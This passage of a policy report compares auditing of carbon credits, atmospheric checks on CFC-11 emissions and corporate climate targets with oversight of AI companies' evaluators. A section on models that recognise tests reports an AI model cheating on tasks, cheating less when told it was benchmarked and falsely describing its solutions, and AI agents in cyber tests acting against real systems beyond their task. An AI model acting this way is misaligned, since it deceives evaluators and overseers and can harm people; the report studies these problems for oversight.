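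Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and produces HFC-23 as waste equal to 1.5% of that amount. It burns the 150 tonnes of HFC-23 and earns 1,755,000 credits. If it runs the process less carefully and the waste rate doubles to 3%, it earns another 1,755,000 credits. At €10 a credit, the extra waste is worth €17.55 million.

The CDM's method for these projects included safeguards against this. Two Russian JI projects used them at first but dropped them in June 2011 and backdated the change to January 2010. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, report that waste gas production then rose abruptly to unprecedented levels. A third Russian project, which destroyed sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas, never had the safeguards and showed a similar increase once it could earn credits. Schneider and Kollmuss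 compared the plants' monitoring data with historical levels and found that most of the increase came from a higher waste rate, not from higher output. They estimated that the projects received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66% to 79% of all their credits for the periods without safeguards.

The auditors missed other problems besides the incentive. According to the original project plans, the factories had burned some HFC-23 before the projects began, and DNV confirmed this. According to the revised documents, they had burned none, and another auditor, Bureau Veritas, confirmed that. Some reports listed negative gas leaks, which are physically impossible, and Bureau Veritas didn't flag them.

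Kollmuss told reporters that the researchers could not prove fraud, and Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre rejected the criticism, according to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Schneider found that factories in similar CDM projects produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't earn credits for destroying it. But another study, reported by Carbon Pulse, found that some CDM projects had received too many credits and others too few, and that the errors may have cancelled out. The CDM's total for this gas could therefore still be right, but that doesn't explain the sudden increase in Russia.

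### Three-quarters of Joint Implementation credits

To assess JI as a whole, Kollmuss and colleagues drew a random sample of 60 projects and read the available documents. They checked when each project had started, whether it would have been profitable without credits and whether similar projects were already common. They found the case for additionality implausible for 73% of the credits and questionable for another 12%.

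JI had issued 872 million credits by March 2015, and about 95% came from countries with large surpluses of allowance units. The possible increase in global emissions is therefore:

872 million × 0.73 × 0.95 ≈ 605 million tonnes

The largest group of projects claimed to prevent fires in Ukrainian coal waste heaps, mostly by digging out the leftover coal. These 78 projects earned 26% of all JI credits. Almost all registered in 2012, at least four years after they started, so it is hard to believe they needed the credits. Their combined figures implied that they produced around 30% of Ukraine's coal.

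The researchers acknowledge that their ratings were subjective and relied on limited public information. Even so, the overall result would look good only if a great many of the projects were rated differently.

In the sample, 77% of the projects that Bureau Veritas approved made implausible claims, compared with 12% of those that other firms approved. Bureau Veritas worked on projects that earned 78% of all JI credits, and its market share grew towards the end of the scheme. People in the market told the researchers that thorough auditors generally charged more than superficial ones. Auditors seem to have competed by lowering their prices and standards, although the sample was small and Bureau Veritas may have worked where the worst projects were.

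Weak supervision was a problem as well as payment by clients. The international committee couldn't punish auditors for work done under a host country's own rules, and most host countries didn't supervise them. In Germany, where projects also chose and paid their auditors, 97% of credits came from project types the researchers rated highly.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on their clients. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator, which required certain factories to submit a yearly audit by a firm that the factory hired.

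The old rules included safeguards. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a dishonest firm. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. The researchers estimated that proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common type, would cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

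The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- **Random assignment:** each plant had to use the auditor that the researchers assigned to it.
- **Central payment:** a common fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
- **Back-checks:** engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
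- **Accuracy pay:** in the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors had placed 73% of their readings just under the limit, where they would look acceptable without seeming too good. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

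The new rules made such false readings about 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution under the new rules. So the improvement didn't come merely from using better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than in the other group. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit. Accurate reports probably changed behavior mainly where owners expected a serious penalty.

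The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't tested it on a separate random group. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor with a higher fee but no back-checks could still skip the measurements, and an auditor who faced back-checks but needed clients would still profit from a reputation for leniency. The results also cover only two years, and the colleges might have begun colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

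### Carbon markets still let clients pay

In voluntary carbon markets, where companies buy credits to support their own climate claims, most project developers still choose and pay their own auditors. Giles and Coglianese (2025) argue in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* that auditors hired this way can't guarantee that credits are real. They examined 95 projects registered with Verra, the largest voluntary registry, that earlier research or investigations had identified as earning too many credits. Of the 33 auditors Verra approved at the time, 21 had worked on at least one of these projects, according to the researchers' replies to critics, reprinted in REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*.

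Giles and Coglianese's study suggests that the problem extends beyond a few bad firms, but it can't show how often audits fail because they deliberately chose bad projects. They also stress how much audits depend on the auditor's judgment. Giles counted more than 100 judgments in a single audit, according to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025). Giles and Coglianese report that, in another case, an auditor accepted a forest project's claim of zero fire risk after seeing unattended fires on the site.

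Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* replies that clients pay for audits in almost every regulated industry: "Who else would?" Verra says that four auditors did most of the problematic validations. It suspended four auditors over 37 rice projects, and since 2024 it has scored auditors on their performance. This is more oversight than most JI auditors faced. But the Gujarat experiment shows that a common fund can pay auditors instead. Verra also has a conflict of interest, because its fees rise with the number of credits.

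Recent reform proposals differ in how far they go. ICVCM, a council that sets quality standards for voluntary credits, makes ten recommendations in *Oversight of Validation and Verification Bodies* (2026). ICVCM's *Strengthening high-integrity carbon markets* lists clearer rules on conflicts of interest among them and also calls for a larger number of qualified auditors. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) recommends that developers stop choosing and paying auditors. In the Paris Agreement's new credit market, clients still pay their auditors, according to Drilled, a climate news outlet. A UNFCCC note describes a shortage of auditors there too.

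### Who should choose and pay an AI company's evaluators?

An outside evaluator that depends on AI companies for work has even more reason to please them than a Gujarat auditor did. If there are only half a dozen leading developers, an evaluator that loses one may lose a sixth of its potential clients, and the other five may hear that it is difficult to work with. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but they doubt that this is enough without oversight.

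A pooled fund would help if it set the fee before testing began and paid enough for thorough work. With only six contributors, however, one departure could sharply reduce the budget. To prevent this, companies should pay several years in advance, or a law should require them to contribute. The fund also wouldn't remove the influence of other contracts between evaluators and developers.

The CDM panel's proposed ban on auditing clients who buy other services from the auditor would address those contracts, but it could leave very few eligible evaluators. Suppose four firms can test for biological risk, and each has recently worked for three of the six developers. On average, only two firms would be free to review any one developer. If one of them were busy, the assigning body would have only one firm left to assign. A ban on future side contracts, with a waiting period for past ones, would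 be more practical.

Most of the panel's objections to central assignment are easier to answer for AI. The assigning body could ask each evaluator in advance about its staff, specialties and conflicts of interest. In Gujarat, the researchers assigned plants to audit firms according to how many certified teams each firm had. If six developers each released four models a year, a small office could arrange the 24 reviews. Evaluators need time to learn a developer's systems, so an assignment of about two years would make more sense than a new evaluator for every model. The assigning body's income shouldn't depend on how many models pass.

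The Gujarat auditors mostly measured pollution, whereas AI evaluators must also judge whether a test was hard enough and what its result means. The experiment is good evidence that better incentives can stop auditors from inventing readings, but weaker evidence that better incentives would improve these judgments.

### Repeat checks when there are few reviews

Rechecking one review in five would be a weak threat to an AI evaluator that completed only four a year. It would have about a 41% chance of getting through the year without a recheck:

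0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

It would be better to have a second team repeat part of every review. If 10 of a review's 40 test results are unreliable, repeating 8 tests at random gives about a 92% chance of including at least one of the 10. This works with any number of clients, although the second team must be skilled enough to recognize a bad result.

AI evaluations are easier to repeat than pollution audits because a second team can test exactly the same version of a model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. The second team should also design some tests of its own, in case the original ones were too weak. Both kinds of testing require the developer to give the second team enough access.

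Accuracy pay would be harder to copy. Competent teams may honestly disagree, so a bonus for agreement could encourage them to avoid findings that others might dispute. A better approach is a theoretical proposal that Duflo and colleagues mention, in which a supervisor secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. The assigning body could give evaluators a test model with a hidden ability, or add a false entry to a set of records. It could then reward those who found the problem, though finding planted problems wouldn't guarantee finding real ones.

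### Suspending an evaluator that is hard to replace

The threat of losing accreditation is only credible if other auditors can do the work. In late 2008, some sectors of the CDM had three or fewer accredited auditors, and the shortage caused significant delays. By September 2009 the scheme had 27 auditors, and the CDM Accreditation Panel thought that the board could suspend one or two and still leave projects enough choice. AI evaluation could easily have a shortage like that of 2008, particularly in specialties such as biological risk.

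Partial suspension would help. According to the CDM Executive Board's *Modalities of the Suspension*, the board suspended another auditor, JACO, in only nine sectors. Similarly, an AI evaluator with a weak biology team could keep testing for cyber risk. The panel also considered a reserve system, in which the board would directly hire auditors to finish a suspended firm's work. A government testing institute could finish a suspended AI evaluator's work if it had enough staff.

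Without other evaluators in reserve, companies waiting to release models would press the accrediting body to reinstate a suspended evaluator quickly, even if its work was still poor. The 2026 White House accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, so anyone implementing it would have to decide that first. Low standards could end a shortage of auditors but would repeat the mistake for which the CDM board faulted TÜV SÜD. A pooled fund could instead pay for trainees to join real reviews under experienced evaluators, which would be slower but would eventually make suspension a more realistic threat.

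## Checking reported emissions against atmospheric measurements

Scientists can estimate how much of a gas people released by measuring how much of it is in the air, without relying on the polluter's figures. A polluter can choose its auditor or withhold a document, but it can't control these measurements. In 2018 researchers used this method to find signs that someone was secretly making a chemical that governments had banned worldwide.

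### From a concentration to an emissions estimate

For a long-lived gas that spreads around the globe, the basic calculation is:

emissions = amount destroyed + change in the amount in the air

CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, makes a good example because it has no natural source. Between 2002 and 2012 the air held about 248 parts per trillion on average, and the concentration fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year. Each part per trillion weighs about 24,000 tonnes across the whole atmosphere. Sunlight high in the atmosphere breaks the gas down slowly, destroying roughly 1/57.5 of it each year. So, in tonnes a year:

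- **Destroyed:** 248 × 24,000 ÷ 57.5 ≈ 103,500
- **Change in the air:** −2.1 × 24,000 ≈ −50,400
- **Emissions:** 103,500 − 50,400 ≈ 53,000

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Montzka, Dutton and colleagues used a more detailed model and estimated 54,000 tonnes, plus or minus 3,000.

This gives a world total but doesn't show where the gas came from. To find the source, researchers need a station close enough to record a rise when polluted air arrives, and a weather model to trace where the air has been. If one tonne an hour from a certain province would raise the reading by 2 parts per trillion in that day's winds, and the reading rises by 6, the province probably emitted about 3 tonnes an hour. In practice, many places contribute to each reading, so researchers start with a rough map of emissions, calculate what the station should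 have recorded, and adjust the map until it fits thousands of readings taken in different winds.

Researchers estimate the error range by repeating the calculation with slightly different measurements, starting maps of emissions and weather models, and seeing how far the results spread. The starting map sometimes comes from official inventories, which makes the result less independent of the inventories being checked. One way to test the map's influence is to start instead with emissions spread evenly over the land.

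Some errors affect every year's estimate in the same way. For global CFC-11 emissions in 2019, researchers put the uncertainty in their estimate at ±5,000 tonnes, but it doubled to ±10,000 when they included uncertainty about how fast the atmosphere destroys the gas. If they have that rate wrong, their yearly totals will all be too high or all be too low, so they can be more confident about a change between years than about any single total.

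### The return of CFC-11

Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, governments agreed to end CFC production worldwide by 2010. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam and cooling equipment still leaked CFC-11, but this stock was shrinking, so scientists expected its atmospheric concentration to fall faster and faster.

Instead, it fell at a steady rate until 2012 and then at about half that rate. Montzka and colleagues calculated that emissions had risen by about 25%, or 13,000 tonnes a year (give or take 5,000).

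The researchers considered several innocent explanations. Changes in air circulation could account for at most half of the apparent rise. Old foam could be responsible only if its leak rate had doubled in 15 years, which seemed improbable. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by half, which suggested new emissions in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, air with extra CFC-11 had begun to contain more of other industrial chemicals that come largely from eastern Asia. The researchers concluded that the most likely cause was new, unreported production.

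Measurements in Hawaii were made too far from the source to identify it. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan that regularly receive air from eastern China. Eastern China's CFC-11 emissions were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly because of Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces, as the researchers explain in Dialogue Earth. This rise made up at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The stations received too little air from western China and many other parts of the world to show where the rest came from.

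The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the *New York Times* had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11. The Chinese government inspected factories in 2018 and 2019 and announced tougher enforcement, although its inspectors found only small amounts of production compared with the rise in emissions. Emissions then fell quickly. The table shows the later estimates, in thousands of tonnes a year:

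| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7 |
| 2014–2018 (2014–2017 for China) | 69 | about 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

The timing suggests that exposure and enforcement worked, though it can't show how much each contributed. The first publication came about five years after the rise began. By then factories had probably put a lot of new CFC-11 into foam, where atmospheric measurements can't detect it until it leaks. Estimates of this stock at the start of 2020 range from 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes.

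Measurements can also show that a treaty is working. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that China's emissions of CFC-12, a related banned gas, kept falling, but noted that the country had lacked such checks after 2020. In July 2026, governments considered more regional monitoring and possible pilot stations, according to IISD.

The Montreal Protocol doesn't restrict ozone-damaging chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products. IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* describes a projection that 3.6% of these chemicals will escape, seven times the earlier estimate. These leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery by 6 to 11 years, even if every government complies with the protocol.

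### Methane leaks and British refrigerants

Methane measurements have revealed large errors in official figures. In 2018 a team led by Ramón Alvarez of the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, estimated that the US oil and gas industry had emitted 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, about 60% more than the government's inventory showed. The team measured emissions at individual sites, scaled the results up to the whole country and checked them against aircraft measurements over several gas-producing regions. Aircraft can measure methane upwind and downwind of a region, and researchers can then calculate the region's emissions from the difference and the wind speed.

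The gap was about 5 million tonnes of methane, equivalent to roughly 140 million tonnes of CO2, or about a third of Britain's total emissions in 2022. Inventory compilers multiplied the number of wells, valves and tanks by average leak rates, and the researchers thought this missed malfunctioning equipment. A few badly leaking sites can emit far more than the average. The gap therefore didn't prove that companies had lied.

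The British government makes a similar comparison every year. The Met Office, the national weather service, combines measurements from tall masts in Britain with those from Mace Head on Ireland's west coast, where clean Atlantic air provides a baseline. The government publishes the resulting emissions estimates beside the inventory figures but doesn't replace one with the other. Switzerland and Australia also compare the two.

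These comparisons sometimes show that a government has reported too much. In 2016 Daniel Say of the University of Bristol and colleagues found that Britain's 2010 inventory figure for HFC-134a, a refrigerant, was almost twice their atmospheric estimate. They suspected the inventory's assumptions about car air conditioning, particularly how often garages refilled it. The atmospheric estimate alone couldn't have identified those assumptions as the likely source of the gap, but it gave researchers a reason to check the inventory's assumptions.

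### Why CO2 is harder

Atmospheric measurements can rarely be used to settle a dispute about a country's CO2 emissions. Plants and soils take up and release more than ten times as much CO2 each year as people emit by burning fossil fuels. These natural flows change with season and weather, and a CO2 molecule from a power station is nearly always identical to one from a forest.

Carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, can help separate them. It has all decayed in fossil fuels, so air polluted by burning them contains proportionally less of it. But the tests are expensive, few stations do them, and carbon-14 from some nuclear plants complicates the results in countries such as Britain.

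Official figures for fossil fuel CO2 are also fairly accurate, so an atmospheric estimate has to be very precise to improve on them. China emits well over 10 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. An estimate accurate to within 10% could be off by more than 1 billion tonnes, nearly three times the 380 million tonnes that Myllyvirta couldn't account for in the country's carbon intensity figures.

Satellite measurements can work better for a single large power station on a clear day. In *Digital technologies*, Hsu and Schletz examined three projects, including Climate TRACE, a group of organizations that uses satellite images and AI to estimate emissions from individual facilities. They found that such projects could provide an alternative to self-reported data but still needed clear rules on data quality. They also warned that private monitoring might displace reporting systems based on public law.

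### Three outside signals about AI companies

Outsiders can gather some evidence about an AI company without relying on its own reports, although AI has no direct equivalent of atmospheric measurements. They can test released models, estimate how much computing power the company uses, and collect reports of incidents.

**Tests on released models** are the most direct check. Anyone with an account can test whether a model gives dangerous instructions and whether the safeguards described in the company's safety report fail under attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, studied more than 30 advanced systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But when a model refuses a dangerous request, an outsider often can't tell whether it lacks the ability or its safeguards are blocking it. The company can also change the model after the test. Ordinary users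 can't test a model that only employees can use, and government testers can only if the company gives them access.

**Data on computing use** could point to an unlisted model if the uses in a company's AI inventory add up to less than its chips could do. A company with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days over 90 days. If its declared training runs, experiments and customer service used 8.1 million, the remaining 900,000 would be enough to run 10,000 chips for the whole period, as in the earlier training example. But if an outside evaluator's estimate of total use is only accurate to within 10%, the error could be as large as the gap, and there might be no hidden training run.

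Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into checking that declared uses are accurate and checking that there are no undeclared ones. They describe six approaches:

1. Security features built into chips that record what the chips do.
2. Devices that intercept data passing between chips.
3. Sensors that measure signals such as power use.
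4. Programs that protect and encourage whistleblowers.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. Work by national intelligence agencies.

Satellite images are a weaker supplement because they can show that a company has built a large data centre, but not what its chips are calculating. Baker and colleagues think operators will probably be able to get around the first three approaches until the technology improves a great deal.

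In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because relatively few companies make advanced chips, whereas a developer could spread one training run over many sites. They also doubt that power use alone would show what chips were doing if the operator wanted to disguise it.

Both papers mainly consider governments that might try to cheat on a treaty. A private company would probably find it harder to hide a large training run than a government would, because its electricity supplier, chip seller and cloud provider all keep records that a regulator with legal powers could ask for. But even perfect records wouldn't show whether the company had tested a model. The company could also improve an existing model with much less computing power than training the original took.

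**Incident reports** show what models do outside the company's tests. A bank may notice an unusual fraud, or a programmer may find that an AI agent has tampered with a project. They can even reveal problems with an in-house model if it reaches someone else's computer. But they will miss most cases in which staff stop the model in time, and victims often don't know that AI was involved, let alone which model. Investigators may need the developer's logs to trace an attack. An increase in reports may also mean only that more people are using AI, so outsiders would need usage figures to interpret it.

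All three signals are therefore weak for models used only in-house. Computing data might suggest that such a model exists, and an incident might reveal what one did, but outsiders would be unlikely to learn anything before the model caused trouble. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews are more promising in the short term because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues caution that nobody knows how well these methods would work, because much depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Evaluators working inside a company could also see in-house models, but only if the company allowed it or a law gave them access.

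The CFC-11 case suggests how to use weak signals. Measurements from Hawaii couldn't identify a factory, but they gave other scientists a reason to look more closely. Similarly, an unexplained gap in computing use shouldn't count as proof that a company broke its promise, but it could oblige the company to answer questions within a fixed time and, if the answers didn't explain the gap, to let inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for monitoring technology that doesn't exist yet.

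### Models that recognize tests

Measuring CFC-11 doesn't change how it behaves, but an AI model may recognize a test and respond differently than it would in ordinary use. System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, have recently described more signs that models recognize tests.

As a result, a dangerous model may look safe. In November 2026, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

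The experiment took only a couple of days and used one deliberately revealing line, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a more ordinary coding task. In some other tests it described its own solutions falsely, so the cheating at first looked like a grading error. An outside evaluator who relied on the model's explanation could easily have missed the cheating.

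Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions.

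The two findings may be compatible. The line in peralice's experiment mentioned behavior, so it may have hinted at the purpose of the test as well as revealing that there was one. In any case, an evaluator can't correct for the problem by assuming that models always behave better when they are being watched.

Evaluators have often read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this is becoming less dependable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. This affects supervision in everyday use as well as testing, because developers commonly use one AI model to watch another by reading its actions and reasoning. The institute had expected something like this. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to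 assess how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), had found that some of the changes were happening faster than the institute anticipated.

More realistic tests would help, but they can be dangerous. UK AISI gave AI agents internet access in a cyber test because real attackers would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents acted against real systems and took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) describes this as one of several incidents in the field. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet controls and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work. Tighter controls make tests safer, but they may also make the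 environment more artificial and therefore easier for a model to recognize.

Atmospheric scientists set their error ranges by repeating a measurement under different assumptions, and evaluators could do something similar. They could run each important test in several versions, some openly labelled as tests and others disguised as ordinary work, and publish all the results. For the task that peralice used, a report would give cheating rates of both 7% and 34%, instead of whichever one the evaluator measured. If the results differed widely, the company should plan its safeguards around the worse one. Close agreement wouldn't prove much if the model had recognized every version as a test.

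The best comparison is with records of real use, as in Hsu and Arnesen's work, but the company holds those records. An outside evaluator would need to draw its own random sample of them, with users' personal details removed. Otherwise the company could select the conversations in which its model behaved well.

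## Corporate climate targets after their deadlines

Thousands of companies have promised to cut their emissions by a certain year, often without any law requiring it. These targets are the climate case most like AI safety frameworks, because businesses make the promises. The companies also hold most of the evidence about whether they met their targets, just as AI companies hold the records of how people use their models. In a study of more than 1,000 companies whose targets expired in 2020, researchers could not find the outcome for almost a third.

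### How a company sets a target

A corporate target needs a base year, a deadline and a list of the emissions it covers. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used set of accounting rules, sorts emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own boilers, furnaces and vehicles, and scope 2 covers emissions from producing the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers the rest of the value chain, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of the product. Most of a typical carmaker's emissions are in scope 3, because its customers burn fuel when they drive its cars.

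The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a British charity that assesses corporate targets, publishes their exact wording in its *Target Dashboard*. The Armenian packaging company Hytex Plastic, for example, promises to cut its scope 1 and 2 emissions by 50.4% between 2024 and 2032. It also promises "to measure and reduce its scope 3 emissions", but gives no figure or date, so almost any reduction would fulfil this promise.

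Some targets limit emissions per unit of business instead of total emissions. In 2017 Finnair promised to cut its carbon intensity by about 17% between 2013 and 2020, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). An airline that cut emissions per passenger by 17% while carrying 30% more passengers would still emit about 8% more in total:

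0.83 × 1.30 ≈ 1.08

SBTi's *Landscape analysis* notes that mergers and sales can also distort the figures. A company that sells a cement plant will report lower emissions even if the new owner runs the plant as before. To keep the comparison fair, the seller has to remove the plant from its base-year figure too.

### What the SBTi approves

Validators had approved the climate targets of more than 11,600 companies by August 2026, according to SBTi's *Ten things companies need to know* (2026). A validator checks whether a target covers the required emissions and calls for cutting them fast enough to fit a path to net zero by 2050. At net zero, a company has cut its emissions as far as it can and pays to remove as much carbon from the air as it still emits.

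Unlike Paris reviewers, the SBTi judges whether a target is adequate, and it does so before the company has acted on it. The SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026) states that neither the initiative nor its validators independently verify companies' emissions data.

Companies must also review their targets against the SBTi's latest criteria every five years. *Forging the Next Chapter* (Smith, 2025) gives the example of a company that published its first validated targets in March 2021, which has until the end of March 2027 to submit new ones if the old ones no longer meet the criteria. This review does not check the company's emissions against its targets.

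The new standard, which takes effect in February 2027, adds a check on results. At the end of each five-year cycle, companies will report their progress, and larger ones will need an outside firm to verify the figures. However, companies only have to make their "best efforts". A company that misses its target can set another if it has used the means available to it and tried to overcome the obstacles. The SBTi also plans to require a minimum amount of progress, but the standard doesn't include a figure.

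The new target starts from the company's latest emissions. Take a company that emits 100,000 tonnes in 2025 and plans to cut this in a straight line to zero by 2050. It should emit 80,000 tonnes in 2030 but actually emits 95,000. A new straight line from there gives:

| Year | First plan | After the miss |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100,000 tonnes | 100,000 tonnes |
| 2030 | 80,000 | 95,000 |
| 2035 | 60,000 | 71,250 |
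| 2050 | 0 | 0 |

Because it missed its target, the company now has to cut 4,750 tonnes a year instead of 4,000 to reach zero by 2050. By then it will have emitted about 187,500 tonnes more than it first planned, or almost two years' worth of its 2025 emissions. Warming depends on cumulative emissions, so the delay adds to warming even if the company reaches zero on time.

NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Corporate Net Zero Standard v2.0* warns that a standard this flexible may suit a broad range of companies without clearly rewarding the most ambitious.

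### What happened to the 2020 targets

In 2025 the journal *Nature Climate Change* published a study by Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu of 1,041 companies with targets ending in 2020. The companies had reported their targets and emissions to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data. The researchers summarize an earlier version of the work in Lu, Kim and Jiang's *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*:

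| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8% |
| No outcome found | 320 | 31% |

Finnair's 2020 target was one of those that disappeared from company reports. The airline's financial statements for that year did not mention the target, but it had set two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

Among the companies that reported an outcome, 88% had met their targets, but this probably overstates the success rate for the whole sample. The researchers could use emissions data to check 117 of the 320 companies that reported no outcome. All 117 had targets for total emissions, and 63% of them would have missed. If the same were true of all 320, about 290 companies in the sample would have missed their targets, or 28% instead of 8%. This is a rough estimate, since the other companies may have had different kinds of targets.

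Companies that missed their targets seldom publicized the failure. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88. Only 26 acknowledged the shortfall, and 16 of those used plain words such as "missing". None of the 88 issued a press release about it. The researchers found news coverage of just three of the failures and none of the targets that had disappeared. They also found no significant effect on share prices, trading volumes, shareholder proposals, media sentiment or environmental ratings. New targets, however, brought publicity and better ratings.

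The three companies in the news were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three had admitted missing their targets. Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets?* reports that shares in FedEx and Kraft Heinz fell relative to the market after the news articles appeared, though it mistakenly swaps the numbers of companies that met and missed their targets. The two falls could easily be a coincidence, but a company deciding whether to admit a failure could reasonably conclude that silence was safer.

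The study has several limits:

- The companies supplied the data themselves, and those willing to report to CDP may not be typical.
- The researchers searched two news databases, so they may have missed some coverage.
- With only 88 failures, they could have overlooked a small effect on share prices. Investors who followed a company's yearly emissions may also have expected the miss.
- The deadline fell in the first year of the pandemic, when lockdowns cut many companies' emissions and probably helped some of them meet their targets.

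The researchers' agreement with CDP also bars them from naming the 320 companies whose targets disappeared, so readers can't ask those companies for an explanation.

A company that met its target might have cut its emissions without one. In *Corporate net zero targets*, Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) compared large companies that adopted net-zero targets with similar ones that had not, before and after adoption. They found little evidence of large or immediate emissions cuts. Most estimates suggested gradual reductions, but the data were too noisy to be sure. Some companies improved their climate planning, often starting shortly before they announced the target.

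### Commitments removed and targets rewritten

A company can join the SBTi's list by promising to submit a target, normally within 24 months. The SBTi used to delete companies that missed this deadline, which made it hard for researchers to identify them. In November 2022 it announced that it would keep them on the list with the label "commitment removed", according to S&P Global.

In March 2024 the SBTi revealed that it had removed the net-zero commitments of 239 companies, including Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart. Trellis' *After their net-zero pledges expired, these companies set a course without SBTi* (2025) found that only 17 of them later had a net-zero target validated. The SBTi explained that the companies had signed up before its net-zero standard existed and that some could not follow through. A company could lose its commitment without giving up on climate action. Microsoft and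 Walmart already had validated near-term targets, and Unilever said it still aimed for net zero by 2039, under a different definition.

Other companies change a target after announcing it. Tatlow (2026), in *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target*, gives examples from the Net Zero Tracker, a database of government and company pledges:

| Company | What changed | Where the company disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
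| Shell | Dropped a 45% cut in net carbon intensity by 2035; changed its 2030 target from 20% to 15–20% | Small print on page 49 of a report |
| UBS | Delayed a target from 2025 to 2035 | Page 44 of a report |
| HSBC | Delayed net zero for its operations, travel and supply chain from 2030 to 2050 | A web page |
| Wells Fargo | Dropped its scope 3 targets | A dropdown menu on its website |
| Volvo | Changed its 2030 target from a 75% cut to 65–75% | A press release |

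Some of these companies disclosed their changes more openly than others. Volvo issued a press release, and Shell printed the old target for comparison. But both replaced a single figure with a range that includes the old number, so a lower one is now enough to meet the target. Tatlow wants companies to keep old targets online and publicize changes as prominently as the original promises.

### Who writes the rules

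Companies have a stake in the standards as well as in their own reports. A standards body needs companies to use its rules and often depends on their expertise or fees, so it has a reason not to be too strict. For example, companies pay the SBTi to validate their targets, which creates a milder version of the problem with carbon credit auditors. The SBTi has moved validation into a separate company, but it owns that company.

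Campaigners have accused companies of using this influence. In a joint letter, ECOS (2026) and other environmental groups urged the SBTi to reject corporate requests to weaken its new standard without scientific backing.

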